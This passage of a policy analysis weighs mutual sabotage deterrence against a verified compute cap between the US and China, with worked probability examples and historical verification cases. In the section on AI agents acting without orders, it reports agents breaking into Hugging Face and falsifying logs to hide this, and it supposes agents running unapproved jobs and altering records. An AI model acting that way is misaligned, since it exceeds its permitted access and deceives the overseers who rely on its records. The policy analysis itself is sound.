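Mazarr's broadest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear stability. In his account, the two sides in the Cold War avoided war because neither could gain from a first strike. Under MAIM, both sides would keep first strikes ready as a matter of policy. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government watching the other's research for the moment to attack. Arnold similarly warned in AI Frontiers that if one side thinks its rival suspects it of being close to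 superintelligence, it may expect an attack and decide to strike first.

The racing game from earlier can show how MAIM might strengthen or damage a cap. The first row below repeats the original short-breakout case. In the other rows, a state that races alone may be sabotaged. If the sabotage stops its project, that state gets 2 and the saboteur gets 4. The numbers are again invented.

| | Both keep the cap (R) | It races alone (T) | Both race (P) | Only its rival races (S) | Confidence needed to hold |
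|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 10 | 9 | 3 | −5 | 89% |
| Sabotage works half the time | 10 | 5.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 44% |
| Sabotage works one time in ten | 10 | 8.3 | 3 | −4.1 | 81% |
| Works half the time, with fear of mistaken attacks | 7 | 5.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 70% |
| Works one time in ten, with fear of mistaken attacks | 7 | 8.3 | 3 | −4.1 | over 100% |

Reliable sabotage makes the cap much safer, because a state gains less by racing first and has less to fear from a rival that does. But if states that keep the cap also expect to be attacked by mistake, keeping it is worth less to them. In the last row, a government races even if it is certain that its rival will not.

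A short breakout time moves states toward that last row. It leaves less time for sabotage to work and forces governments to act on weaker evidence, so states that are not attempting a breakout have more reason to fear being sabotaged by mistake. MAIM can therefore reduce the incentive to race first when breakouts are slow and easy to see, but it does so by institutionalizing a readiness to strike first. When breakouts are fast, that readiness may remain while most of the deterrent effect is lost.

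Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that each make its own programs hard to destroy by hiding, dispersing and defending them. He calls this a Resilient Equilibrium. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also want to deter conflict by making AI systems more resilient, without holding back American progress. These plans aim to reduce the incentive to strike, but they do nothing to stop a state that wants to build superintelligence. Mazarr's plan also depends on powerful AI arriving unevenly and in many small steps, as he expects. He accepts that a single sudden threshold could change leaders' calculations.

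### Could MAIM enforce a compute cap?

The idea of using force to uphold a limit on AI is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* that countries that agree to halt frontier AI should be willing to bomb a rogue data center outside the agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to agreements, since a wary government is unlikely to stop its own work unless it can detect and block cheating by others.

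A cap would in turn provide some of what MAIM lacks. Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. The middle column below is mostly based on his doubts about MAIM, and the last column applies the same conditions to a cap with inspectors.

| Condition | Line at fully automated AI research | Line at a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| The rival must cross the line to get the dangerous system | Probably, but only at the last stage | Yes, while such systems need many chips |
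| Others can monitor the line | Doubtful | Much easier with inspections |
| Governments can state the line clearly | Doubtful | Yes, as a number |
| The threatener is able to carry out the threat | It can probably delay the project | Much the same, but with more time |
| The threatener is willing to do so | Doubtful between nuclear powers | Doubtful, especially for a small violation |
| The threat outweighs the prize | Doubtful | Somewhat better if the prize is still far off |
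| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Probably | Probably |

The cap helps most with the line. Governments would agree on inspections in a treaty instead of trying to extract them by threats, which would break the circle Abecassis describes. If a government expelled the inspectors, both sides would recognize it.

Drawing the line earlier does not make the threat of a missile strike more believable, however. A state that slightly exceeded a legal limit would still be far from a dangerous system, and few leaders would risk nuclear war over the violation. If they waited until the danger was obvious, they would lose the extra time that the earlier line gave them. Threats to cut off chip supplies or resume training are easier to believe, but a threat to resume training only works if the state making it can catch up.

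The threat would also be more acceptable from a government that followed the same limit itself. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own. The United States would have more reason to compromise if China offered to slow down too, as it would under a shared compute cap. But both governments would have to agree to the cap before the crisis, because sabotage without an agreement gives the target another reason to hide what it is building.

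Force would be a more credible way to uphold the cap against a country without nuclear weapons, as the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran suggest. Between the United States and China, sabotage could at best support a cap that already left both sides with a long breakout time, and could not make up for a short one.

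## How could ambiguous activity be taken for a violation?

A government has to decide that a breakout is happening before it can respond to it. Under a compute cap, most of its evidence would come from electricity use, deliveries, cameras and chip records, and lawful work leaves traces in all of them. A government with a year to investigate can usually send somebody to look. If it has only a few weeks, it may have to decide whether to attack before it knows if its rival has broken the cap, and so risk either attacking an innocent rival or letting a guilty one finish.

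### Lawful work that resembles a breakout

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. A popular service may keep a hundred thousand chips busy day and night, which can look much like a training run from outside the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart from power consumption and similar measurements if a well-resourced state wanted to deceive them. The owner could help by briefly letting inspectors see its code, so that they learn what its ordinary work looks like.

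Companies also replace their chips every few years. For some weeks, a site may hold more than its declared number because new chips arrive before the old ones leave. A new power line might feed a secret cluster, a lawful extension or a nearby town. If a camera at a loading dock goes dark, the cause may be a storm or somebody covering the lens. Armed forces run secret computers for work such as codebreaking and weapons design, and they would keep a rival's inspectors away from these computers whether or not they were also training a forbidden model on them.

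Lost records could look like a gross breach of a legal cap on computation even when the chips' owner is far from building a dangerous system. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which the owner registers what its chips have done, inspectors check the register, and the owner then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). Suppose a site with 100,000 chips loses 3 percent of a year's records, which leaves about 26 million chip-hours unexplained. At the speed assumed in the first section, the chips could have performed about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. That is nearly 40 times a cap of 10²⁴, but only 8 percent of the large run in that section's example.

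Inspectors can't watch only the biggest sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. Watching more sites produces more false alarms. If inspectors check 100 sites every month and one check in a hundred raises a false alarm, they will have about 12 a year.

A crisis would probably also increase the innocent activity that could be mistaken for a violation. Intelligence agencies would use their models more, companies would rush to take delivery of chips before a blockade, and armed forces would become more secretive.

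### What an alarm is worth

Suppose inspectors check a rival's site 1,000 times, using invented numbers for illustration. The rival is violating the cap in 2 percent of these checks, or 20. The inspectors' system raises an alarm in 90 percent of the violations, or 18. It also raises an alarm in 5 percent of the 980 lawful cases, which adds 49 false alarms.

*chance that an alarm means a violation = 18 / (18 + 49) = 27%*

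The system correctly classifies at least 90% of violations and at least 90% of lawful cases. Nearly three out of four alarms are still false, because lawful cases are so much more common than violations.

Whether a government should attack at 27 percent depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that missing a breakout costs nine times as much as attacking by mistake:

*attack if (chance of a violation × 9) > (chance of no violation × 1)*

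This holds whenever the chance of a violation is above 10 percent. The government would therefore attack after a single alarm, while believing its rival was probably innocent.

This result depends largely on the nine-to-one ratio. If the government thought a mistaken attack could start a nuclear war and was therefore as bad as a missed breakout, it would need to be more than 50 percent sure of a breakout before attacking. The rule also assumes that attacks always work. If they stopped only half of all breakouts, the threshold would rise from 10 to 18 percent.

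A second check helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. For example, inspectors might visit the building after satellites raise the alarm. If the visit is as accurate as the satellites were, a second alarm raises the chance of a violation from 27 to 87 percent, and an all-clear lowers it to 4 percent. The government then has a good reason either to act or to leave its rival alone.

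The table compares three policies over the 1,000 cases, counting 1 for a mistaken attack and 9 for a missed breakout.

| Policy | Mistaken attacks | Missed breakouts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Attack after the first alarm | 49 | 2 | 67 |
| Attack only if the second check agrees | about 2 | about 4 | about 37 |

Waiting for the second check nearly halves the harm of attacking after the first alarm, but only if there is time for it. Suppose the first alarm comes one month into a breakout, the second check takes two months, and the response takes six. If the breakout takes 12 months, the government can wait for the check and finish its response with three months to spare. If the breakout takes eight months, waiting would make the response a month late, so the government can respond in time only by skipping the check and acting on the 27 percent probability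 from the first alarm, which would let it finish a month early.

A crisis also changes the chance that a first alarm reflects a violation. If violations occur in 10 percent of cases instead of 2 percent, that chance is 67 percent. But if the surge in lawful activity also raises the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent, it falls to 33 percent. Officials may notice that violations have become more likely but overlook the rise in false alarms.

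No government would know these rates in advance, since nobody has yet operated a compute cap. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, points out that the most important judgments in international politics also tend to be the most subjective. Here the subjective judgment is how often a rival cheats. If the right figure is 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent, the same alarm means only an 8 percent chance of a violation, and the government in the example should not attack. Two honest advisers could therefore look at the same photograph and disagree about going to war because they started with different estimates of how often the rival cheats.

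### Reading the worst into the evidence

An intelligence officer who misses a breakout may be blamed for a national catastrophe, while people often forget a false warning, so officers have a reason to raise the alarm on weaker evidence. Suppose this increases the share of violations they catch from 90 to 98 percent but raises the rate of false alarms from 5 to 20 percent. An alarm would then mean only a 9 percent chance of a violation, just below the point at which attacking makes sense. A president who didn't know the standard had changed would still take it to mean a 27 percent chance. The president would also be counting the danger of a missed breakout twice, because the officers had already allowed for it in deciding to give the warning.

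Secrecy makes ambiguous evidence harder to resolve. A cheating government has reason to turn inspectors away, but an honest one may also refuse, either to protect military plans or a company's methods or because it fears that inspectors will pick targets for a later attack. If honest governments often refuse access, a refusal is weak evidence of guilt, but in a crisis other governments may treat it as proof of a violation.

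Even good evidence may fail to reassure a government that already sees its rival as hostile. Suppose that before an inspection, a government is 80 percent sure its rival is cheating. If an inspection as accurate as the earlier ones finds nothing, the government should still put the chance of cheating at 30 percent. That is above its 10 percent threshold for attacking, so it attacks despite the clean inspection. If it also treats the lack of evidence as proof that the rival hides things well, no inspection could reassure it.

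Some accusations would be insincere. A government that wanted to leave the cap could accuse its rival of cheating first and blame it for the cap's collapse. If it would make the accusation whether or not it was true, the accusation gives other countries no evidence of cheating. But those countries and the accused may not know whether the accuser is sincere.

Washington and Beijing already argue about activities that would matter under a cap. A White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). American officials also say that several Chinese companies have copied the abilities of American models on an "industrial scale". China's government disputes both claims. The two countries have no agreed way to gather evidence about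 copying or to decide which kinds are improper. Without such procedures, each side could keep believing its own account of a suspected breakout until the breakout time ran out.

### Attacking without proof

Even a government that reads the evidence correctly may attack an innocent rival. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) analyzes a state that can invest in greater military power and a rival that can attack to prevent it. Unlike the rising state in the commitment problem described earlier, this state chooses whether to grow stronger, and the outcome depends on whether its rival can see that choice.

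The threat of a preventive war deters a state from investing if the investment would be fully visible, so there is no war. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish its program in secret and present the world with the result. Its rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. State B can start a secret program that costs 24 and would be worth 100 if B finished it. State A can attack, which costs B 40 and stops any program. A has a 50 percent chance of finding proof of a program in time, and always attacks if it does. If A never attacked without proof, B would expect to gain from building:

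*0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 − 24 = 6*

A therefore can't rely on waiting for proof. But if A always attacked, B would waste its money by starting a program, so it wouldn't start one, and A would be attacking for nothing. Neither policy can last. If a missed program is nine times as bad for A as a mistaken attack, then in the model's equilibrium B builds about 18 percent of the time. When A finds no proof, it attacks one time in five, and nine out of ten of those attacks hit a state that has no program.

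If A's chance of finding proof rises from 50 to 60 percent, B expects to lose 8 by building, even if A attacks only when it has proof. B therefore stops building, so A has no reason to attack on suspicion. In this example, a modest improvement in monitoring can remove the danger, but the danger can return if the breakout time becomes even modestly shorter, because A then has less time to look for proof.

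Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely governments are to launch them against states that are not arming. They illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. By the same logic, gathering all the chips in a few places under a compute cap could make such a war more likely, because an attack would work well.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* examines a different kind of uncertainty, about how power will shift. It argues that models of war usually assume that states know this, whereas real governments have to estimate it from past and present strength. When a model includes this uncertainty and lets governments keep updating their estimates, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer of them. A government that expects a better estimate next year has a reason to wait for it, but that estimate might come too late if a rival could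 finish a breakout in six weeks.

### Kumchang-ri, Iraq and the Soviet biological program

In August 1998, news reports revealed that American intelligence had found an underground site at Kumchang-ri, northwest of North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear center. Officials thought it might hold a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*. Either would have undermined the 1994 deal under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium program.

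In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, the State Department's former North Korea desk officer, doubted the reports and argued that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence American policy. He had seen on his own visits that the country put many kinds of facilities underground, and he wanted the United States to inspect the site before drawing any conclusions.

NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* recounts that North Korea first described the site as a food store and demanded $300 million for access. North Korea later accepted food aid instead. In May 1999, nine months after the first reports, 14 Americans spent three days there and found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex. According to a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department's full report in June concluded that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium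 reactor, especially one like the one at Yongbyon. A second team found the site unchanged a year later.

North Korea could have removed equipment during those nine months, but it could not easily have changed the size and layout of the tunnels, most of which were still bare rock. This made the all-clear convincing. A visit to a suspected data center would reveal less, because the owner could remove the chips and leave an ordinary hall. Inspectors would need continuous records of where the chips had been. A visit to one site also could not clear a whole country. North Korea was later found to be enriching uranium elsewhere, and in 2010 it showed American visitors a hall full of centrifuges.

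Inspections in Iraq did not prevent the 2003 war. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a much larger nuclear program than Western intelligence had expected, and Saddam Hussein spent years obstructing them. By October 2002, American intelligence agencies had concluded that he possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear program. Inspectors returned that November and found no stockpiles. On March 7, 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and its search teams found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear program.

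Washington was so suspicious from the start that a few months of clean inspections did little to reassure it. Saddam had also encouraged the error, because he wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had such weapons. People still dispute whether American leaders believed their own case. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons, but found no sign that political pressure had changed those judgments. Critics reply that senior officials claimed more than the agencies had told them.

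Iraq's breakout time was not short enough to force the decision to invade in 2003. The inspectors had asked for several more months, and there was no evidence that Iraq would have a nuclear weapon before they finished. A long breakout time gives a government time to check its suspicions, but the government may not use that time or believe the result.

There is also the opposite danger, that a real violation will be taken for something innocent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

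The convention gave other countries no right to inspect the laboratory. Western governments learned how big the program was only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The Soviet Union had violated the convention for most of two decades, while its rivals suspected this but could not prove it.

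These cases can't show how often governments misjudge their rivals, because they are famous partly for how they turned out. Officials also draw conflicting lessons from them, since those who remember Iraq will want more proof before accusing a rival, while those who remember Sverdlovsk will worry that proof may never come.

### AI agents that act without orders

A government may also blame its rival for something that no official ordered. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. They tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

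OpenAI itself took days to work out that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. By its own account, the attack ran from July 11 to 13, and the company reached that conclusion on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Suppose the agents had entered a Chinese military network during a confrontation over Taiwan. For about a week, Washington could not have explained the intrusion to Beijing, because OpenAI itself had no explanation. Chinese investigators might have traced hundreds of coordinated attackers to a leading American company and found that someone had tampered with the evidence. Tampering usually suggests that a person knew the act was wrong, but an AI agent may do it only as a way to finish its task.

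AI agents could also directly cause an apparent violation of a compute cap. If an agent used its company's chips for unapproved experiments, inspectors would find unexplained chip-hours and perhaps altered records. The company would sincerely deny having started a forbidden run.

More accidents of this kind should make governments slower to blame each other. Imagine that Beijing traces ten intrusions a year to American AI systems, and that American officials ordered eight of them. If runaway agents cause ten more, the share that officials ordered falls from 80 to 40 percent. But officials who did order an attack could then blame a runaway agent, so Beijing would have less reason to believe that excuse when it was true.

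Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that AI incidents are either accidents during research or deliberate attacks. A country harmed by one would have to work out quickly which it was, while most of the evidence was on the other country's computers. The incident channel the two governments are planning would help only if the harmed country believed what the other told it.

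### The false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also produce the false evidence itself. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an error from that spring, during the war with Iran. An American intelligence report wrongly said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military prepared to intercept it.

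An analyst with US Special Operations Command Pacific had used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard report, which officers treated like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

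The story rests on CNN's four anonymous sources. The Defense Department told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports, and it neither confirmed nor denied the incident. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. Later articles, including AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, repeat CNN's account without independently confirming it.

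In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary for The Intercept based on CNN's reporting, Biddle (2026) argues that the error could have led to human extinction. One of CNN's sources did say that it "almost started a war". But boarding a cargo ship is several steps away from a nuclear exchange, and an earlier false accusation led only to a diplomatic quarrel. In 1993 the United States claimed that the Chinese ship Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none.

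If CNN's sources are right, the incident is useful evidence about misreading, though it had nothing to do with a limit on AI. Armed forces began to act on a single wrong assessment and stopped after a second check, which officials had just enough time to make. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai, who sees a danger in putting speed before verification.

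Governments monitoring a compute cap would probably use AI to sort through photographs, power readings and chip records. If the first and second checks relied on the same model, they could repeat the same mistake. In the earlier calculation, two alarms meant an 87 percent chance of a violation. If half of the first check's false alarms had a cause that always set off the second check too, that chance would be only 39 percent. Officials who thought the checks were independent would attack with far more confidence than the evidence justified.

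## Is a compute cap more stable than an open race?

One argument for letting the United States and China race in the open instead of signing a compute cap is that, without rules, neither government can mistake lawful work for a violation. The opposing argument is that a race leads both countries into the same danger, with no inspectors to warn them as they approach it.

### Two years away or four months away

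Suppose both countries are two years of full-speed work away from a dangerous system, and each would need nine months to counter a rival's final push, three to detect it and six to respond. In an open race, both are four months away after 20 months. The time left is in effect a breakout time, and it shrinks every month. A cap with a four-month breakout time would stop both countries at that point and allow inspections, while a cap that started today would hold them two years away.

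| | Open race | Cap with a short breakout time | Cap with a long breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How suddenly power could shift | Slowly at first, perhaps very fast near the end | Within months of a decision to break out | Over a year or more |
| What rivals can see | What companies publish and spies discover | Declared chips and sites, until the inspectors have to leave | The same, with time to check unclear evidence |
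| What acting first gains | A little more lead over a rival that is also working | A head start over a rival that has stopped | Little, because the rival can restart in time |
| What a false alarm costs | Usually more money and more haste | Possibly the agreement, or a mistaken attack | A dispute and an inspection |

A country gains less by acting first in an open race than under a cap, because in a race its rival is already training. Under a cap, a rival that noticed a breakout on the day it began might still need two months to restart its own training. In a race, a country that began working a quarter faster than its rival would need eight months to gain a two-month lead. The two-month restart delay is half of a four-month breakout but only a twelfth of a two-year one.

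Even a two-year breakout could end suddenly if AI systems speed up the last stage of the research. Under a cap, though, the inspectors' departure would have warned other governments long before then. In an open race, those governments might not be able to tell the faster last stage from the work before it.

A cap can also move from the last column to the middle one even if the rules stay the same. Gan finds that two countries can sustain a pause only while the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either gains from cooperating. This condition becomes harder to meet as chips accumulate and breakout times shorten. In one worked example, the pause is sustainable through month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

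If Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS is right that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, the country in second place would have more time to respond, with or without a cap. The situations in all three columns would then be more stable than they look.

### How a cap could make a crisis worse

A legal limit has to be a number, but the danger does not rise sharply at that number. Suppose a cap allows training runs of up to 10²⁴ operations. On 100,000 chips at the speed assumed in the first section, a run 2 percent above the limit would take about 17 minutes longer than one 2 percent below it. The two models would be practically identical, but training the larger one would violate a treaty, whereas in an open race neither run would attract attention.

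A cap also prevents some false alarms, because each government has already agreed to accept its rival's activities below the limit. Without a cap, any large new data center might look like a bid for dominance. A cap causes more false alarms than it prevents only if a lot of lawful activity takes place close to the limit, or if inspectors often misjudge how close that activity is.

Secret cheating can gain a country more when everyone else has stopped than when they are racing. In a race, a country that secretly works 20 percent faster than its rival gains a two-month lead over ten months. If the rival has stopped, a secret project running at half of full speed gains five months in the same time. The advantage depends on how much the cheater can hide, because a project running at less than 20 percent of full speed would gain less than the two months available in the race. A low cap makes small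 hidden stocks of compute more important, as Schelling's missile example suggested.

Gan gives another reason why a follower that cheats would take longer to catch up than one would expect from the size of the leader's lead. A country in second place advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's discoveries. As it closes in on a leader that has stopped, it has fewer discoveries left to pick up, so its progress slows.

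Trust can also collapse much more suddenly under a cap than in a race. In the earlier short-breakout example, a government needed to be 89 percent confident in its rival's restraint to keep the cap, so a drop from 90 to 88 percent would make it leave. The rival can foresee this and leave first. In a race, the same loss of trust might lead to a slightly larger budget.

The collapse of a compute cap would release a lot of capacity for training at once. If two countries each had a million chips serving customers, both could switch them to training in the same week. In an open race, many of those chips would already be training models, so there would be less capacity to switch.

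### Would China cheat?

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published an especially blunt case against limits on AI in July 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favors such limits because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts to make American companies obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party ensures that nobody in China does. They add that China is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up.

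Skeptics of arms treaties point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and to the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms agreements. They also think treaties can leave the honest side ignorant, because a country that stops developing a weapon learns less about it while a cheater keeps learning. Under a compute cap, a government that had stopped training frontier models might become worse at recognizing what a rival's secret model could do.

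The history of the Versailles treaty points to a weakness in response more than in detection. Dodge and Hochberg write that the other countries knew about the German violations but lacked the political will to act. In the terms of the warning margin, detection was fast enough, but the response never came. Better inspection of data centers would not fix a similar lack of will to enforce a compute cap.

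They call verification almost impossible, partly because the same AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon. Nothing that an inspector could count has changed in between. This is a good objection to rules about how people use AI. It is weaker against a compute cap, which limits chips and training runs. (The two also disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument, which does not make it wrong.)

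Dodge and Hochberg extend the objection to computing time, which they say no inspection or ceiling can control. Yet they want strict export controls on chips, including those already in circulation, and enforcing these would also require knowing where the chips are. Unlike a cap, export controls could be imposed by the United States without China's cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that chips get past the present controls. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over a scheme that allegedly hid the true destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

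Inspectors could see more than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes cameras to show whether anyone has moved or tampered with chips, and checks of building designs to rule out hidden rooms. Implausible claims would also warrant further inspection, such as a company saying it had spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. But such information is too coarse to prove compliance by itself, and inspections for hidden clusters work less well if a state can spread its training over many small sites. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip might still expose this.

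Suppose Dodge and Hochberg are right about China's intentions and China starts six months behind. A hidden Chinese project working at a tenth of full speed would need five years to catch an American program that makes no progress, while one working at half speed would need one year. So even a government certain that its rival will cheat should ask how much cheating the inspectors would miss.

Countries other than China also have a motive to cheat. Scher and Thiergart observe that the benefits of more capable AI go mainly to its developers, while the risk of catastrophe falls on all of humanity. An American president who thought a better model would win a dispute over Taiwan would face the same temptation and could act on it openly by leaving the treaty.

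Dodge and Hochberg recommend that the United States seek superiority over China by denying it advanced technology and moving as quickly as possible. They do not show that the result would be stable. They accept that states sometimes go to war over interests they value highly, but they do not consider whether China might attack American data centers to avoid permanent inferiority.

### Could faster progress bring clarity?

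Sarah Kreps has a different reason for wanting a faster race. She starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Governments that can't tell whether a rival's new technology is defensive tend to assume the worst. She thinks this explains much of the danger of the early nuclear age, when deep uncertainty between 1945 and 1962 contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

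AI progress is harder to see than missiles because it consists of data and code and happens in private data centers, which is why Kreps fears a long wait for AGI. AGI might end the uncertainty. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would affect a crisis and help leaders anticipate how a rival might interpret their next move. If several governments used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a dangerous step.

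Her argument is a serious problem for a long-lasting cap, which would prolong this uncertain period. If the chance of a disastrous miscalculation is 1 percent a year, the total chance is 14 percent over 15 years and 26 percent over 30. But if hurrying doubled the yearly chance to 2 percent, the total over 15 years would also be 26 percent. And if inspections under a cap reduced the yearly chance to 0.3 percent, the total over 30 years would be only about 9 percent.

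Miles Brundage, in a separate chapter of the same collection, gives reasons to expect that haste would increase the yearly danger. Companies used to hold back new models for months, but they now allow only days or weeks for outside testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage and Kreps also disagree about how much time is left. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, there is no long period of uncertainty left for a faster race to shorten.

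Kreps also assumes a fairly open race, in which rivals could see how models perform on tests and how large their training runs are, even if the methods remained secret. She admits that a country that shared this information could lose out to one that did not, and that China might prefer secrecy. To make progress visible, she suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. Inspectors would need the same tools to enforce a cap, so a cap could provide the openness she argues for without the speed she also favors.

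However, AI cannot help leaders understand each other until it works. During the race, they would still depend on whatever their rivals chose to reveal. The systems that might help would arrive at about the same time as the sudden shift in power that leaders feared.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program to reach AGI first, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman argue against this kind of plan in "The Manhattan Trap". They accept the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, without claiming to know that it would. They also assume that governments understand this and want to survive. From these two assumptions, they argue that racing would be self-defeating.

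If superintelligence would neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent, that rival would see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence. It might respond with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. It might do so even if it believed it would lose a full-scale war, because it would also lose its independence if it did nothing.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of such a war. First, the rival might not realize what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing to build it either, and the fear that justified the American project would be unfounded. Second, the project might stay secret, but the enormous data centers it needs are difficult to hide. Third, the rival might not attack because it expected to win the race, in which case the United States could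 not count on winning.

A country that reached superintelligence first would not necessarily win. It would also have to avoid war, keep control of its system, and prevent whoever ran the system from taking over the state. If it had an 80 percent chance of getting past each of these dangers, a figure invented for illustration, its chance of getting past all three would be only 51 percent.

The trap is weaker for a country that wants economic growth and does not expect to dominate anyone. It is also weaker if Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike are correct, because a rival whose nuclear weapons still worked would have less reason to attack. But in that case there would also be much less reason to race.

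Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying an agreement because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the ordinary economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, take nearly the opposite view of military AI, arguing that it is so similar to civilian AI that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Both views could be right, because a huge training run may be easy to recognize even if the purpose of a finished model is hard to determine. But a breakout that used commercial data centers would not look separate from the ordinary economy until late.

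*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why the prospect of catastrophe might fail to slow a race. It first calculates how large a prize would have to be before a nuclear power struck first:

*smallest prize worth a first strike = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π*

Here π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and I is any other loss from acting. With π at 90 percent and I at 10, the prize has to exceed 22 to justify acting if D is 100, and 122 if D is 1,000, so the reason to wait is stronger when a nuclear war would do more damage.

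In the paper's AGI race, the size of the disaster does not change a country's incentive to race. A country that waits faces the same risk of catastrophe, because its rival builds the dangerous system anyway, and it also loses the race. The paper assumes that second place is worth almost nothing and that the loser cannot retaliate.

A cap can restore the reason to wait if the rival also waits. Suppose a dangerous system brings an expected loss of 100 to everyone, whoever builds it, and a gain of 50 to its builder. If the rival builds one, a country loses 50 by racing and 100 by waiting, so it races. If the rival holds back, the country still loses 50 by racing but loses nothing by waiting. It should therefore wait if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back.

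An open race would provide no agreed way to gain that assurance. AI-driven research could also give one side a sudden lead that outsiders learn about only when a company announces it. Dodge and Hochberg describe what may be an early example. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. No agreement entitled other governments to hear about this sooner. Dodge and Hochberg see the disclosure as a reason to keep ahead of China, but it could also make Beijing fear what American companies have not announced.

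Such fears would worsen existing disputes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects a race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war, though it also says that the effects of such powerful AI on international relations are very hard to predict.

### RAND's two models of the race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which RAND published in June, models the path to AGI as a game between the United States and China. It begins with a single prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. The equilibrium is therefore mutual sabotage, and neither country can improve its position by changing its policy alone.

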